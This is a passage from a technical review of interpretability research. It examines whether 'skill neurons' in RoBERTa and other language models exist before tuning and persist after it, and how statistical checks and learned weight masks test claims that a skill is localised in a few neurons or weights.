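On the five binary tasks, the best neurons in the pre-trained model predict labels far better than those in the random model, so pre-training must have made label information available in single neurons. The hand-written prompts presumably had far fewer than 127 tokens, which would give each neuron fewer chances to score well and make the 83.3% on SST-2 more impressive.

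Tuning still makes the top neurons better at predicting labels on most tasks. On SST-2, it cuts the top neuron's error rate from 21.9% with a random prompt to 8.4%. On MNLI, more than four-fifths of the improvement comes only with tuning. On the topic tasks, however, the top neurons predict labels almost as well with a random prompt as with a tuned one.

The TweetEval results don't support the claim. With untuned prompts, neurons from the pre-trained model scored barely better than neurons from the random models, whose 48.3% is probably the share of the most common label. The pre-trained neurons may still have carried some information about the labels. If two neurons separate three labels only weakly, a logistic regression may achieve its best accuracy by choosing the most common label nearly every time. Scores for the two binary subtasks would show whether the neurons contained such a weak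 signal.

#### Is it the same neuron?

The results for untuned prompts show that the information is present before tuning, but not that the same neurons carry it afterward. Wang and colleagues searched for neurons separately with each kind of prompt, so the neuron that scores 78.1% with random prompts may not be the one that scores 91.6% with tuned prompts. They compared neuron rankings across different label words, but they report no such comparison between untuned and tuned prompts.

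It is also possible for tuning to make a neuron predictive without changing its weights. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the average hidden state on positive reviews and on negative ones, at one soft prompt position. The input to neuron $i$ then differs between the two kinds of review by an average of

$$\delta \cdot K_i = \|\delta\|\,\|K_i\| \cos\theta_i$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle between $\delta$ and the neuron's input weights. Prompt tuning can't change $K_i$, but it can change $\delta$, and training the model to separate the labels probably makes $\delta$ longer in the upper layers.

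With 3,072 neurons in a layer, some will align slightly with $\delta$ even if they are unrelated to sentiment. If the neurons' directions were random, their cosines with $\delta$ would have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{768}$, or about 0.036, and the largest in absolute value would be about 0.13. If $\delta$ is long enough compared with the variation among reviews that share a label, even a cosine this small could let tuning turn an unrelated neuron into a good predictor.

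The random models don't rule this out, because nobody tuned prompts for them. A better control would be to take the tuned model, replace the neurons' input weights with random vectors of the same length, and score these artificial neurons at the same positions. If the real neurons scored much higher, pre-training must have given them some sensitivity to the task.

### Disturbing the neurons in adapter and BitFit models

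For stronger evidence, Wang and colleagues adapted RoBERTa-base to each task without soft prompts, using adapters or BitFit. They then added noise to its neurons in the order found by prompt tuning, which reduced accuracy more than adding noise in random order. They also averaged neuron importance over the two kinds of model and found that neurons from tasks of the same type again mattered most.

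This shows that the neurons' importance doesn't depend on soft prompts. The search identifies them by their activations at soft prompt positions, which adapter and BitFit models don't have, yet disturbing them still does extra damage in those models. Adapters also modify the hidden states between layers, which changes the inputs that most neurons receive. Three training methods would be unlikely to independently give the same neurons a role that pre-training had not prepared them for.

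But the three methods are not fully independent, because they all leave $K_i$ and $V_i$ unchanged. Neurons with long output vectors would be sensitive to noise in all three kinds of model, for reasons unrelated to any skill. The differences between source tasks count against this explanation, since the length of an output vector does not depend on the task used to rank the neurons.

The experiment also doesn't show what the model used before tuning. Suppose pre-training left a neuron that responds to praise and whose output weights happen to favour the right answer. All three methods could learn to use it, even if the pre-trained model had made little use of it. To test for earlier use, one could give the untuned model a hand-written prompt, disturb the skill neurons and measure how far its accuracy falls. Wang and colleagues report no such test.

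BitFit comes closest to changing the neurons because it trains their biases, but it can't change which input pattern a neuron responds to or what the neuron adds to the hidden state. Panigrahi and colleagues separately examine whether copying only the biases from a fully fine-tuned model can transfer a skill.

### What full fine-tuning could change

Full fine-tuning can change a neuron's input and output weights, but Wang and colleagues did not test it. They used prompt tuning, which keeps those weights fixed, as did Ackermann and Ohmer in their replication. Neither set of results on skill neurons shows what happens when the weights can change.

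A direct test would rank RoBERTa-base's neurons on SST-2 before and after full fine-tuning, compare the rankings, and disturb the top neurons from each ranking in both models. Several studies cover part of this test, though mostly with other units or tasks.

#### Fine-tuning can create predictive units

Matton and de Oliveira (2019), in *Emergent Properties of Finetuned Language Representation Models*, compared BERT-base before and after full fine-tuning. They trained a simple classifier on the model's final output vector at a special token that opens the text, using either all 768 dimensions or only the best one. These dimensions are not feedforward neurons, but comparing the two classifiers shows how concentrated the label information is. The table gives accuracy in percent, using all of each dataset's labels.

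| Dataset | Labels | Pre-trained, best dimension | Pre-trained, all dimensions | Fine-tuned, best dimension | Fine-tuned, all dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 2 | 67.0 | 88.0 | 93.7 | 93.7 |
| AG News | 4 | 43.5 | 90.4 | 83.6 | 94.7 |
| DBpedia | 14 | 17.7 | 99.0 | 60.9 | 99.3 |

Before fine-tuning, all the dimensions together reached 88.0% accuracy on IMDB, so most of the information was already there. The best single dimension reached only 67.0%, which rose to 93.7% after fine-tuning. About 7% of the dimensions, or roughly 54, were then more than 93% accurate on their own. In this case, training created highly predictive units rather than revealing existing ones.

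The same may not be true of feedforward neurons. The dimensions that Matton and de Oliveira studied feed directly into the classifier, so it makes sense that training would fill them with label information. Training affects a neuron in the middle of the network less directly, so it may not add as much label information there. Matton and de Oliveira also don't report whether the best dimension was the same before and after training.

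Fine-tuning can also move information between layers. *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?* (2021) looked for the units that best predict linguistic properties, such as parts of speech, in models fine-tuned on GLUE tasks. In RoBERTa and XLNet, the best units shifted from higher layers to lower ones. The least informative 5% of units also became much worse at predicting parts of speech, so the information had become less redundant. BERT showed neither change. These models weren't learning to predict parts of speech, but the result suggests that a unit found before full fine-tuning may not have the same role afterwards.

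#### Attention circuits mostly persist

The evidence of continuity is better for circuits, which are sets of components that together carry out a computation. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama-7B tracks which object is in which box. The model reads seven statements such as "The apple is in Box F" and then has to complete "Box F contains the". They found a circuit of 72 attention heads that was as accurate as the whole model when they replaced every other head's output with its average.

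They then tested the same heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model. One used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small matrices that modify the existing weights.

| Model | Training added to Llama-7B | Whole model | Original 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, full fine-tuning | 82% | 72% |

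Random circuits of the same size scored 0% or 1%. In FLoat-7B, the original heads retain 88% of the full model's accuracy and outperform the full Llama-7B, but they account for only 6 of the 16 points gained in fine-tuning. When Prakash and colleagues searched for circuits in the two arithmetic models, they found 175 heads in each, including nearly all of the original ones, so fine-tuning kept the old circuit and added to it.

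Copying activations from fine-tuned models into the original Llama-7B also improved its performance. The models must still represent the boxes in similar ways, or the copied activations would not have helped.

*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports much the same for GPT-2 fine-tuned on data from the task itself, identifying the indirect object of a sentence. The existing attention heads became more effective and other heads began to perform the same functions, but no new mechanism appeared, even after longer training. This setup is closer to fine-tuning on SST-2 than training on arithmetic and testing on boxes is.

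These studies support the strongest part of the claim, that the pre-trained model already uses the components in question, because the circuits worked before fine-tuning. But the components they studied are attention heads. Prakash and colleagues left every feedforward layer intact, so each model could have relied on different neurons without affecting the result. Also, "the same head" means a head in the same place in the network, and full fine-tuning may have changed its weights.

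The choice of task matters too. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) argues for studying tasks on which fine-tuning substantially improves performance. If a model can already do a task, it has a working mechanism that training can strengthen. The case that skill neurons exist before tuning may be better for sentiment than for MNLI, where RoBERTa's untuned neurons predict the labels poorly.

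### Neurons before and after instruction tuning

Research on feedforward neurons has mostly compared pre-trained language models with versions trained to follow instructions or hold conversations. This training usually updates all the weights, but it teaches a model many things at once instead of training it on the labels of one classification task.

*Flash Interpretability* (2025) used Llama 3.1 8B's output layer to find the word that each neuron's weights promote most. For 75.4% of neurons, that word was the same in the instruction-tuned version. One of these neurons stood for "dog", and forcing its activation to a very high value made the tuned model answer every question about its favourite animal with dogs. The 75.4% may understate the stability, because a tiny change in weights can change the top word when two words are nearly tied.

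A neuron's activations can change after tuning even if its weights are stable. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Instruction-Specific Neurons & Experts*, identified the neurons that were most often active on each of 1,200 instructions, covering six kinds of task from classification to coding. They divided the number of neurons selected in both the original and tuned models by the number selected in either. The ratio averaged 0.51 to 0.62 in two Llama 2 models and 0.38 to 0.43 in Mistral 7B. If the two sets are the same size, they share 55% of their neurons at the lowest of these ratios and 77% at the highest, so a substantial minority of the most active neurons change. Some of that turnover may come from changes in the layers below.

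#### Neurons that predict hallucination

The later study most like that of Wang and colleagues is *H-Neurons*, by Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025). They looked for neurons that predict when a model will hallucinate, meaning that it gives a plausible but false answer. They asked instruction-tuned models trivia questions, ten times each, and kept 1,000 that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. While the model wrote its answer, they measured how large each neuron's contribution was relative to its layer's whole output. They then used a logistic regression that favours small sets to select the most useful neurons.

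It needed less than 0.1% of the neurons in each of six models. On trivia questions, the selected neurons detected false answers with 70.1% to 83.6% accuracy, compared with 56.1% to 68.4% for the same number of random neurons. (Later work has re-examined this result statistically.)

To find out where the neurons come from, Gao and colleagues applied the same classifiers, without retraining, to the pre-trained version of each model. They measured AUC instead of accuracy because activations tend to shift during instruction tuning and AUC doesn't depend on a fixed threshold. The classifiers beat chance for all six models on all three datasets, and the two Mistral models exceeded 0.86 on the trivia questions.

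This is better evidence in one respect than Wang and colleagues' search with untuned prompts, because Gao and colleagues kept both the neurons and their weights in the classifier fixed, whereas Wang and colleagues could pick new neurons. The information was therefore present in the same group of neurons before instruction tuning. But Gao and colleagues compared the result with random guessing rather than with classifiers built from random neurons, which did better than chance in the tuned models and might do so in the pre-trained ones too.

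Gao and colleagues also measured how much instruction tuning had changed each neuron's weights. They ranked all neurons from 0 (most changed) to 1 (least changed), so a random group should average about 0.5. The hallucination neurons averaged about 0.97 in Mistral Small and more than 0.58 in the Gemma and Llama models. They conclude that instruction tuning largely preserves these neurons.

However, their measure favours neurons with large weights. They used one minus the cosine similarity between a neuron's old and new weights. For a small change $\Delta$ to a weight vector $w$, this is approximately

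$$1 - \cos(w, w + \Delta) \approx \frac{\|\Delta_\perp\|^2}{2\|w\|^2}$$

where $\Delta_\perp$ is the part of the change at right angles to $w$. If two neurons change by the same amount and one has weights twice as long, its score is only a quarter as large. The search may well favour such neurons, because it scores them by the size of their contribution. A comparison with neurons of similar weight length would be fairer. The measure also leaves out one of the two sets of input weights that each neuron has in these models, the set that controls how far its gate opens.

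Even if these neurons are stable under instruction tuning, that may not tell us much about fine-tuning on a dataset like SST-2. Instruction tuning doesn't directly train a model to label its own answers as true or false, so there is little reason to expect it to rebuild the neurons that predict those labels. Fine-tuning on SST-2, however, trains the model on the same labels used to score the neurons.

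#### Keystone neurons

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, studied "keystone neurons", attention and feedforward units that seem necessary for almost everything a model does. They looked for units that were highly active on all four of their prompts, which covered general knowledge, mathematics, programming and a non-English language. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, setting 90 of these units to zero reduced scores on all four kinds of test to zero, while disabling 90 random units did little harm.

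Ji and colleagues conclude that pre-training largely establishes keystone neurons in most model families and that later training mainly adds to them. The neurons have a similar distribution across layers before and after instruction tuning, and the two sets overlap strongly in Llama 3 and two Qwen families. In Gemma 3, however, later training replaced many of the keystone neurons, though their distribution across layers hardly changed.

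Instruction tuning can add many keystone neurons. The pre-trained Llama 3.1 8B has 30 and the instruction-tuned version has 90, so at least 60 of the 90 were not in the original set. In Mixtral, the number rises from 151 to 6,400. Part of the difference may be due to the method, because it enlarges the set for each model until performance collapses.

Unlike skill neurons, keystone neurons have activations that are high on every task and vary little, so they are unlikely to distinguish positive reviews from negative ones. They are evidence that a model's most important neurons can persist through later training, but not that the neurons that predict a particular label do.

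Full fine-tuning also changes such neurons. When Ji and colleagues trained all the weights of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 math problems, the weights of its keystone neurons changed by an average of 0.00027, compared with 0.00025 for the rest of the model.

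## Statistical checks on claims that a few neurons hold a skill

A neuron can predict a label and affect a model's answers without being the place where the skill resides. Suppose a model answers "Positive" whenever

$$A + B + r > 1$$

Two neurons have activations $A$ and $B$, both close to 1 on positive reviews and close to 0 on negative ones. The rest of the model contributes $r$, which is 0.4 on half the reviews and −0.4 on the other half, regardless of the label. A search for the single best neuron picks A, because A classifies 981 of 1,000 validation reviews correctly and B classifies 979. The table gives the model's accuracy after various changes, excluding the few reviews that A or B misclassifies.

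| Change | Positive reviews correct | Negative reviews correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | All | 100% |
| Suppress A | Half | All | 75% |
| Suppress B | Half | All | 75% |
| Suppress both | None | All | 50% |
| Suppress A and lower the threshold to 0.5 | All | All | 100% |

Neuron A predicts the label almost perfectly, and suppressing it lowers performance by 25 points, while suppressing a random neuron would not lower it. But neuron B has the same function, and the search might have found B instead on another sample of reviews. After a small adjustment elsewhere, the model can do the task without A.

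The example involves three separate claims. Detection means a neuron's activation predicts the label. Influence means changing the neuron alters the model's answers more than changing comparable neurons does. Localization means the skill is in this neuron rather than in others. Detection and influence hold for A, but localization doesn't.

### Earlier doubts about probing

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, pointed out that a probe, a classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations, can succeed by learning the task itself. Their control task gives each word a fixed random label, so that "cat", for instance, always belongs to class 17. A probe can do well on this task only by memorizing each word's label. They define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On part-of-speech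 tagging, simple linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents this comparison as the baseline for judging a probe.

In most of their tests on multilingual BERT, Antverg and Belinkov could zero about 400 of the 768 dimensions in layer 2 without changing the model's output. When they zeroed the 50 top-ranked dimensions for Spanish gender, the model got 1% of words wrong, compared with 49% when they shifted the same dimensions towards their average values for the other gender. A neuron that seems unimportant under one intervention may therefore matter under another.

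*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, using the standard analyses of the time, found regions that predicted social emotions. The paper warns that interpretability methods, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It recommends testing every finding against explicit alternatives.

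### A five-step protocol

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, propose five checks for claims about small sets of neurons. They try the checks on the neurons that Gao and colleagues had selected as predictors of hallucination by fitting a logistic regression that favours small sets.

That kind of regression is prone to the problem in the example. It minimizes its prediction error plus a penalty proportional to $\sum_i |w_i|$, where $w_i$ is the weight it gives neuron $i$. If A and B have identical activations, the predictions depend only on $w_A + w_B$. Suppose the best total is 2. The sum of absolute weights is $2 + 0 = 2$ if A gets all of it and $1 + 1 = 2$ if A and B share it equally, so the penalty is the same. A tiny difference between the neurons can then shift all the weight to one of them. With a penalty on squared weights, the sums are $2^2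 + 0^2 = 4$ and $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$, so equal sharing has the lower penalty. Statisticians call a solution sparse if the weight is concentrated on a few neurons and dense if it is spread across many.

| Check | Procedure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Find each selected neuron's strongest correlation with any unselected one | More than about 30% exceed 0.7 |
| Stability | Repeat the search on at least five resampled training sets | Average overlap below 0.7 |
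| Sparse and dense rankings | Refit with squared penalties and take equally many top neurons | Fewer than half of the selected neurons reappear |
| Intervention | Suppress or double the selected neurons and compare with random neurons from the same layers | No effect beyond that of the random neurons |
| Overlap | Repeat the search on other datasets and models | Almost no shared neurons |

Each resampled set draws examples from the original with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. Overlap is again the number of shared neurons divided by the number in either set. Cavus and colleagues describe the thresholds as empirical guidelines, and there is no theoretical reason to choose 0.7 in particular.

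### Results for hallucination-associated neurons

Cavus and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B, each with 348,160 feedforward neurons. They drew 2,000 questions from each of three sets: TriviaQA (general trivia), BioASQ (biomedicine) and NQ-Open (questions from the web). The models answered each question ten times, and the researchers kept only questions where all ten answers were correct or all ten were wrong.

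Classifiers using two to nine selected neurons succeeded at detection, reaching AUCs of 0.61 to 0.97 depending on the model and dataset. The other checks on Gemma were less favourable.

| Dataset | Selected neurons | With a correlation above 0.7 | Overlap between resamples | Also in the dense selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

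In total, 19 of the 22 neurons had a correlation above 0.7 with an unselected one. (The TriviaQA row comes from a repeat of the experiment. The original run selected nine neurons.)

Two sets of ten neurons with an overlap of 0.47 share about six, whereas two random sets of ten would almost never share any. The search therefore finds many of the same neurons each time, but not reliably enough to identify a definitive set.

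A correlation of 0.7 also doesn't prove that two neurons are interchangeable. If $y$ is the label, B's correlation with it must lie in the range

$$r_{Ay}\,r_{AB} \pm \sqrt{(1 - r_{Ay}^2)(1 - r_{AB}^2)}$$

Suppose neuron A has a correlation of 0.8 with the label and 0.7 with neuron B. Neuron B's correlation with the label could then be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.99. A more direct test would be to replace each selected neuron with the neuron most correlated with it and measure detection again.

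The comparison across datasets comes close to such a test. Gemma's sets for BioASQ and NQ-Open shared no neurons, yet a classifier trained on NQ-Open reached an AUC of 0.809 on BioASQ, so different neurons can evidently carry much of the same signal. Gemma's TriviaQA and BioASQ sets shared four neurons, and one neuron in layer 16 also appeared in MedGemma's set for BioASQ. No neuron was in all three of Gemma's sets.

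Transfer may depend on how similar the questions are. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) covered six domains, including law, moral reasoning and code vulnerabilities. Across five models, the average AUC fell from 0.783 within a domain to 0.563 on a different one.

#### Small effects of intervention

For the intervention check, Cavus and colleagues used 500 questions and five random seeds. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

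| Model and dataset | No change | Selected neurons suppressed | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, TriviaQA | 49.6 | 47.2 | 49.0 | 48.2 |
| MedGemma, BioASQ | 48.6 | 47.7 | 46.7 | 50.4 |

Suppression lowered accuracy by 2.4 points on TriviaQA and 0.9 on BioASQ. Both drops were statistically significant, and Cavus and colleagues conclude that the neurons have an effect that random neurons don't.

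The figures give that conclusion little support. On TriviaQA, suppressing random neurons from the same layers lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, more than half the effect of suppressing the selected ones. On BioASQ, suppressing random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, twice the size of the change from suppressing the selected ones. The significance test compares suppressing the selected neurons with leaving the model unchanged, not with suppressing random neurons. Doubling the selected neurons' activations also lowered accuracy, so amplifying and suppressing them didn't have opposite effects. The study therefore provides much stronger evidence for detection than for the neurons' influence on the model.

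#### Building the checks into the search

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, tried to avoid unstable selections when looking for neurons that predict errors in references written by Qwen2.5-32B. They searched separately for neurons that predict errors in titles, authors, years, venues and DOIs (permanent publication identifiers). Their regression combines both penalties, which makes it more likely to keep correlated neurons together. They ran it on 20 random half-samples and kept only neurons selected in more than 60% of them. When they shuffled the labels and repeated the whole procedure, no neuron passed.

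This left 30 to 224 neurons per field out of almost 1.8 million. Suppressing those for titles raised the share of correct titles from 76.3% to 82.8%, and suppressing those for authors raised the share of correct author lists from 17.5% to 23.7%. Suppressing random neurons lowered accuracy in all five fields. Suppressing the selected neurons gave better results than suppressing random ones in four of the five, but with so few fields to compare, the p-value was 0.062.

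Multiplying the title neurons' activations by four had a much larger effect, cutting correct titles to 4.7%. Chen and colleagues regard amplification as their clearest evidence of a causal link. However, the same change reduced correct author lists to zero and correct DOIs to 2.4%, so it may have damaged the model's recall in general. Their control only suppressed random neurons, so it doesn't show what quadrupling those neurons' activations would do.

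### When random neurons catch up

Redundancy should also be visible in classifiers built from random neurons. *Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested such classifiers in four language models on medical questions. Its method is closer to the search for skill neurons than Gao and colleagues' regression is, because it scores neurons one at a time and counts a neuron as predictive whether its activation rises or falls with the label. The score is $\max(\text{AUC}, 1 - \text{AUC})$, while predictivity uses accuracy instead of AUC.

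They took the layer that best predicted hallucination and trained classifiers on either its top $k$ neurons or $k$ random ones. The top neurons did better mainly when $k$ was below about 50. By about $k = 300$, the random neurons did as well. In BioMistral, 500 random neurons reached an AUC of 0.807, compared with 0.808 for the best classifier and 0.769 for one that used the whole layer.

Weak neurons can add up in this way if their errors are mostly independent. Suppose each neuron separates the two classes by $d$ standard deviations and any two neurons' errors have a correlation of $\rho$. The average of $k$ neurons then separates the classes by

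$$D = d\,\sqrt{\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}}$$

With $d = 0.2$, $\rho = 0.03$ and normally distributed activations, one neuron has an AUC of 0.56, barely better than chance. Fifty neurons together reach 0.74, and 300 reach 0.78, close to the limit of 0.79. A good classifier built from hundreds of random neurons therefore does not rule out that some neurons are far more informative than others.

The list of top neurons depends heavily on the measurement, which is more troubling for localization. Vankadaru and colleagues ranked neurons by activation and again by the size of each neuron's contribution to the layer's output. The classifiers' AUCs were nearly always within 0.003 of each other, but the two top-50 lists shared about one to four neurons. Lists from different token positions shared at most three.

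They also intervened on the selected neurons, which moved their measure of the output by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.0002 to 0.0096. After correction for multiple tests, none of the 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significantly larger effect for the selected neurons. Some of these comparisons had fewer than 50 hallucinated answers and could easily have missed an effect. The interventions also changed only one layer, so broader ones might work.

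### When neurons can be removed

Some neurons pass a demanding test of localization. In *Decodable but Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) compared two ways of dividing text into four domains, using three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The first division was by academic subject, such as biomedicine and the humanities, and the second was into English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code.

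For each neuron, they divided its average activation size in one domain by the sum of its averages in all four. For a neuron with no preference, this share is 25% in each domain. They then suppressed the 2% of neurons with the strongest preference for a domain and measured the damage to every domain, subtracting the damage caused by suppressing the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

| | Academic subjects | Languages and code |
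|---|---|---|
| Neurons with a share above 60% | None of 939,008 | 0.65% to 1.14% |
| Damage to the target domain relative to the others | At most 2.4 times | 37 to more than 500 times |

A simple classifier could identify the academic subject from the models' activations with more than 85% accuracy, so the activations encoded the subject even though no neurons specialized in it to this degree. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the contrast to the training data. Chinese text and code consist largely of different tokens, so training on them changes different neurons, whereas biology and physics questions share most of their vocabulary.

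This explanation is plausible, but the measure is biased towards it. Like Morcos and colleagues' selectivity index, it uses only average activations, so a neuron whose activations perfectly distinguish biology from the other subjects can still have a share barely above 25%. The absence of neurons above 60% therefore doesn't rule out highly predictive ones. Removing subject neurons also harmed performance on the target subject somewhat more than on the others in all three models, so "not detachable" is a matter of degree.

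Even the removable neurons affected performance outside their domain. Suppressing the code neurons lowered accuracy on math word problems written in English by 16 to 24 points more than suppressing random neurons. The label "code neurons" describes how the researchers found these neurons, which probably do more than handle code.

By this account, sentiment should resemble an academic subject more than a language, since positive and negative reviews use mostly the same words. We would then expect to find neurons that predict sentiment but are hard to remove without harming other abilities.

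### Applying the checks to skill neurons

The evidence on skill neurons predates the protocol and meets it unevenly.

| Check | Evidence on skill neurons | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with random models | Top neurons in tuned models scored higher on all seven tasks | Passed |
| Correlation with unselected neurons | No reported test | Not run |
| Stability under resampling | Several prompts and label words, but no resampled data | Partly passed |
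| Agreement between rankings | No comparison of top neurons under different scores | Not run |
| Random neurons from the same layers | Random neurons from all layers, and neurons ranked for other tasks | Partly passed |
| Overlap across datasets | Similar rankings and shared importance within task types | Passed for related tasks |
| Overlap across models | Wang and colleagues tested only RoBERTa-base. Ackermann and Ohmer also found skill neurons in T5, but the two models have no corresponding neurons to compare | Partly passed |

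Predictivity avoids this weakness of sparse regression because it scores each neuron separately. A's score would not depend on B, and the two would rank first and second. Predictivity also has almost no capacity to memorize labels. By the earlier estimate for useless neurons, the best of RoBERTa's neurons would score only about 52% on SST-2 if the labels were random.

If two neurons each classify 90% of reviews correctly, they can disagree on at most 20% of them. Any two neurons near the top of a ranking like SST-2's must therefore be largely redundant, making mostly the same predictions. Wang and colleagues report a substantial number of highly predictive neurons, so the best one is unlikely to be the only one that predicts the labels well.

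One can work out the result of the correlation check for Zhao and colleagues' arithmetic experiment without running it. Their ten best neurons all had correlations of at least 0.93 with the model's loss, in absolute value. By the formula above, any two of them must have a correlation of at least $0.93^2 - (1 - 0.93^2) = 0.73$ with each other, at the prompt tokens where they scored best. The single neuron they interpreted was therefore correlated above the 0.7 threshold with at least nine other neurons.

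Wang and colleagues tuned five prompts from different starting points, and the top neuron's accuracy on SST-2 varied by only 0.3 points. But the accuracy could be this steady even if a different neuron came first each time. The correlation of 0.87 between rankings with different label words is better evidence of stability, but it doesn't show whether the top few neurons stay the same. Repeating the search on resampled reviews and counting how many of the top 100 neurons recur would settle whether the top neurons are stable, and would take little compute.

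The score can also take consistency into account. *RACE* (2026), by a different group (Wang, Liu and colleagues), estimates each neuron's average contribution in a domain and subtracts a margin for uncertainty. A neuron that contributes a lot on a few inputs and nothing on the rest therefore ranks below one that contributes steadily. Averaging predictivity over five prompts also favors consistent neurons, but less strongly.

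The intervention evidence probably most needs a better control. Comparing the selected neurons with others from the same layers would rule out differences in depth, but in the opening example A would still look special unless the control included B. Cavus and colleagues suggest, but have not yet run, a stricter comparison with neurons that are highly correlated with the selected ones. If disturbing those neurons did as much damage, the selected neurons would still affect the skill, but the skill would not be located specifically in them.

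The evidence for skill neurons is strongest on overlap across datasets. Cavus and colleagues themselves cite the original study's comparison of tasks as a kind of validation that the first report on hallucination neurons lacked. But the evidence lacks effect sizes, which the published z-scores don't show and which Armstrong and colleagues did report for languages.

### Do useful neurons have to be unique?

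Defenders of this research can reply that uniqueness is too strict a requirement, because a network with several copies of a useful signal still uses each copy, and finding one of them is a discovery. Cavus and colleagues largely agree. They say their results refine the claims about hallucination neurons without refuting them, and suggest that each selected neuron may represent a larger correlated group.

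The case for skill neurons is also stronger than the case for hallucination neurons because a single skill neuron appears to separate its classes more widely. The best neurons that Vankadaru and colleagues found separated correct from hallucinated answers by 0.9 to 1.3 standard deviations. A neuron that classifies SST-2 with 91.6% accuracy separates the labels by about 2.8 standard deviations, if activations are normally distributed with equal spread for both labels. Matching such a neuron may take many more random neurons, but no one has reported that comparison for a prompt-tuned model.

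Redundancy does not matter when monitoring or pruning a model, since either task requires only enough good neurons. In the example, keeping B and lowering the threshold preserves full accuracy, much as retuning the prompt can compensate for pruned neurons. Redundancy does matter when removing a skill, because any remaining copy may let the model keep or recover it.

The reply also changes the claim to one about a correlated group of neurons holding the skill. To support that claim, researchers have to identify the whole group, show that disturbing it does far more damage than disturbing a comparable group, and check that other abilities survive. The language neurons meet this standard. For sentiment or inference, the published experiments support the weaker claim that the top-ranked neurons are informative and that the model relies on them to some extent.

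## Learned masks: locating a skill in individual weights

Panigrahi and colleagues looked for skills in the weights themselves, partly because a neuron's activation depends on more than its own weights. They grafted fine-tuned weights onto the pre-trained RoBERTa-base to find how few it needs to perform a task.

### How grafting works

Let $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ and $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ list the model's weights before and after fine-tuning. A mask $\gamma$ has a 1 for every weight to copy and a 0 for every other weight. The grafted model is

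$$\theta_{\text{graft}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \gamma \odot (\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}})$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry. If two weights go from 0.50 and −0.20 to 0.53 and −0.24 in fine-tuning, the mask (1, 0) gives 0.53 and −0.20. The copied weights get no further training.

The aim is to find a mask with very few ones that keeps the loss on the task low. Nobody can try every mask over tens of millions of weights, so Panigrahi and colleagues let the entries take values between 0 and 1 and used gradient descent. They started from a mask $\gamma_{\text{base}}$ that selects the 0.001% of weights that moved most in fine-tuning, gave each weight a trainable number $S_i$, and set

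$$\gamma_i = \gamma_{\text{base},i}\,\big(1 - \sigma(S_i)\big) + \big(1 - \gamma_{\text{base},i}\big)\,\sigma(S_i), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $\sigma(S_i)$ measures how far entry $i$ has moved from its starting value, and it begins near zero for every entry. When it is 0.01, the entry is 0.99 for a weight in the starting mask and 0.01 for any other weight. Training lasts only 100 steps, which keeps the final mask close to the starting one and therefore small.

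The gradient shows which weights the procedure favours:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial S_i} = \pm\,\sigma'(S_i)\,(\theta_{\text{ft},i} - \theta_{\text{pre},i})\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}$$

The sign is positive for weights outside the starting mask and negative for those inside it. A weight tends to enter the mask if fine-tuning moved it far in a direction that lowers the loss. All three factors are tiny at first, which is presumably why the learning rate is ten million.

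### What 8,500 weights recover

Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base to fill in a label word after a hand-written prompt, usually with 4,096 training examples per label. They froze the token embeddings and trained the model with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). They limited each grafting region to 0.01% of the model's weights, which is fewer than 8,500 weights.

The grafted model kept at least 95% of the fine-tuned model's score on all twelve tasks tested at this data size. With only 64 examples per label, it kept 93% to 94% on three tasks and at least 95% on the others.

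Keeping 95% of the score is a lenient standard, because a pre-trained model with a good prompt already does fairly well on some tasks. The table includes two controls of the same size. One copies random weights, which changes the model so little that it should score close to the pre-trained model. The other copies the weights with the highest Fisher information, a measure of how strongly the pre-trained model's output responds to small changes in a weight. The last column shows the share of the improvement over random masks that the learned mask recovers. Scores are percent accuracy, except for QQP, which uses F1, a combination of precision and recall.

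| Task | Fine-tuned model | Learned mask | Fisher mask | Random mask | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.3 | 92.4 | 90.8 | 77.8 | 101% |
| AG News | 92.7 | 91.1 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 94% |
| QNLI | 88.0 | 84.7 | 65.1 | 50.7 | 91% |
| QQP | 79.6 | 76.3 | 57.0 | 51.6 | 88% |

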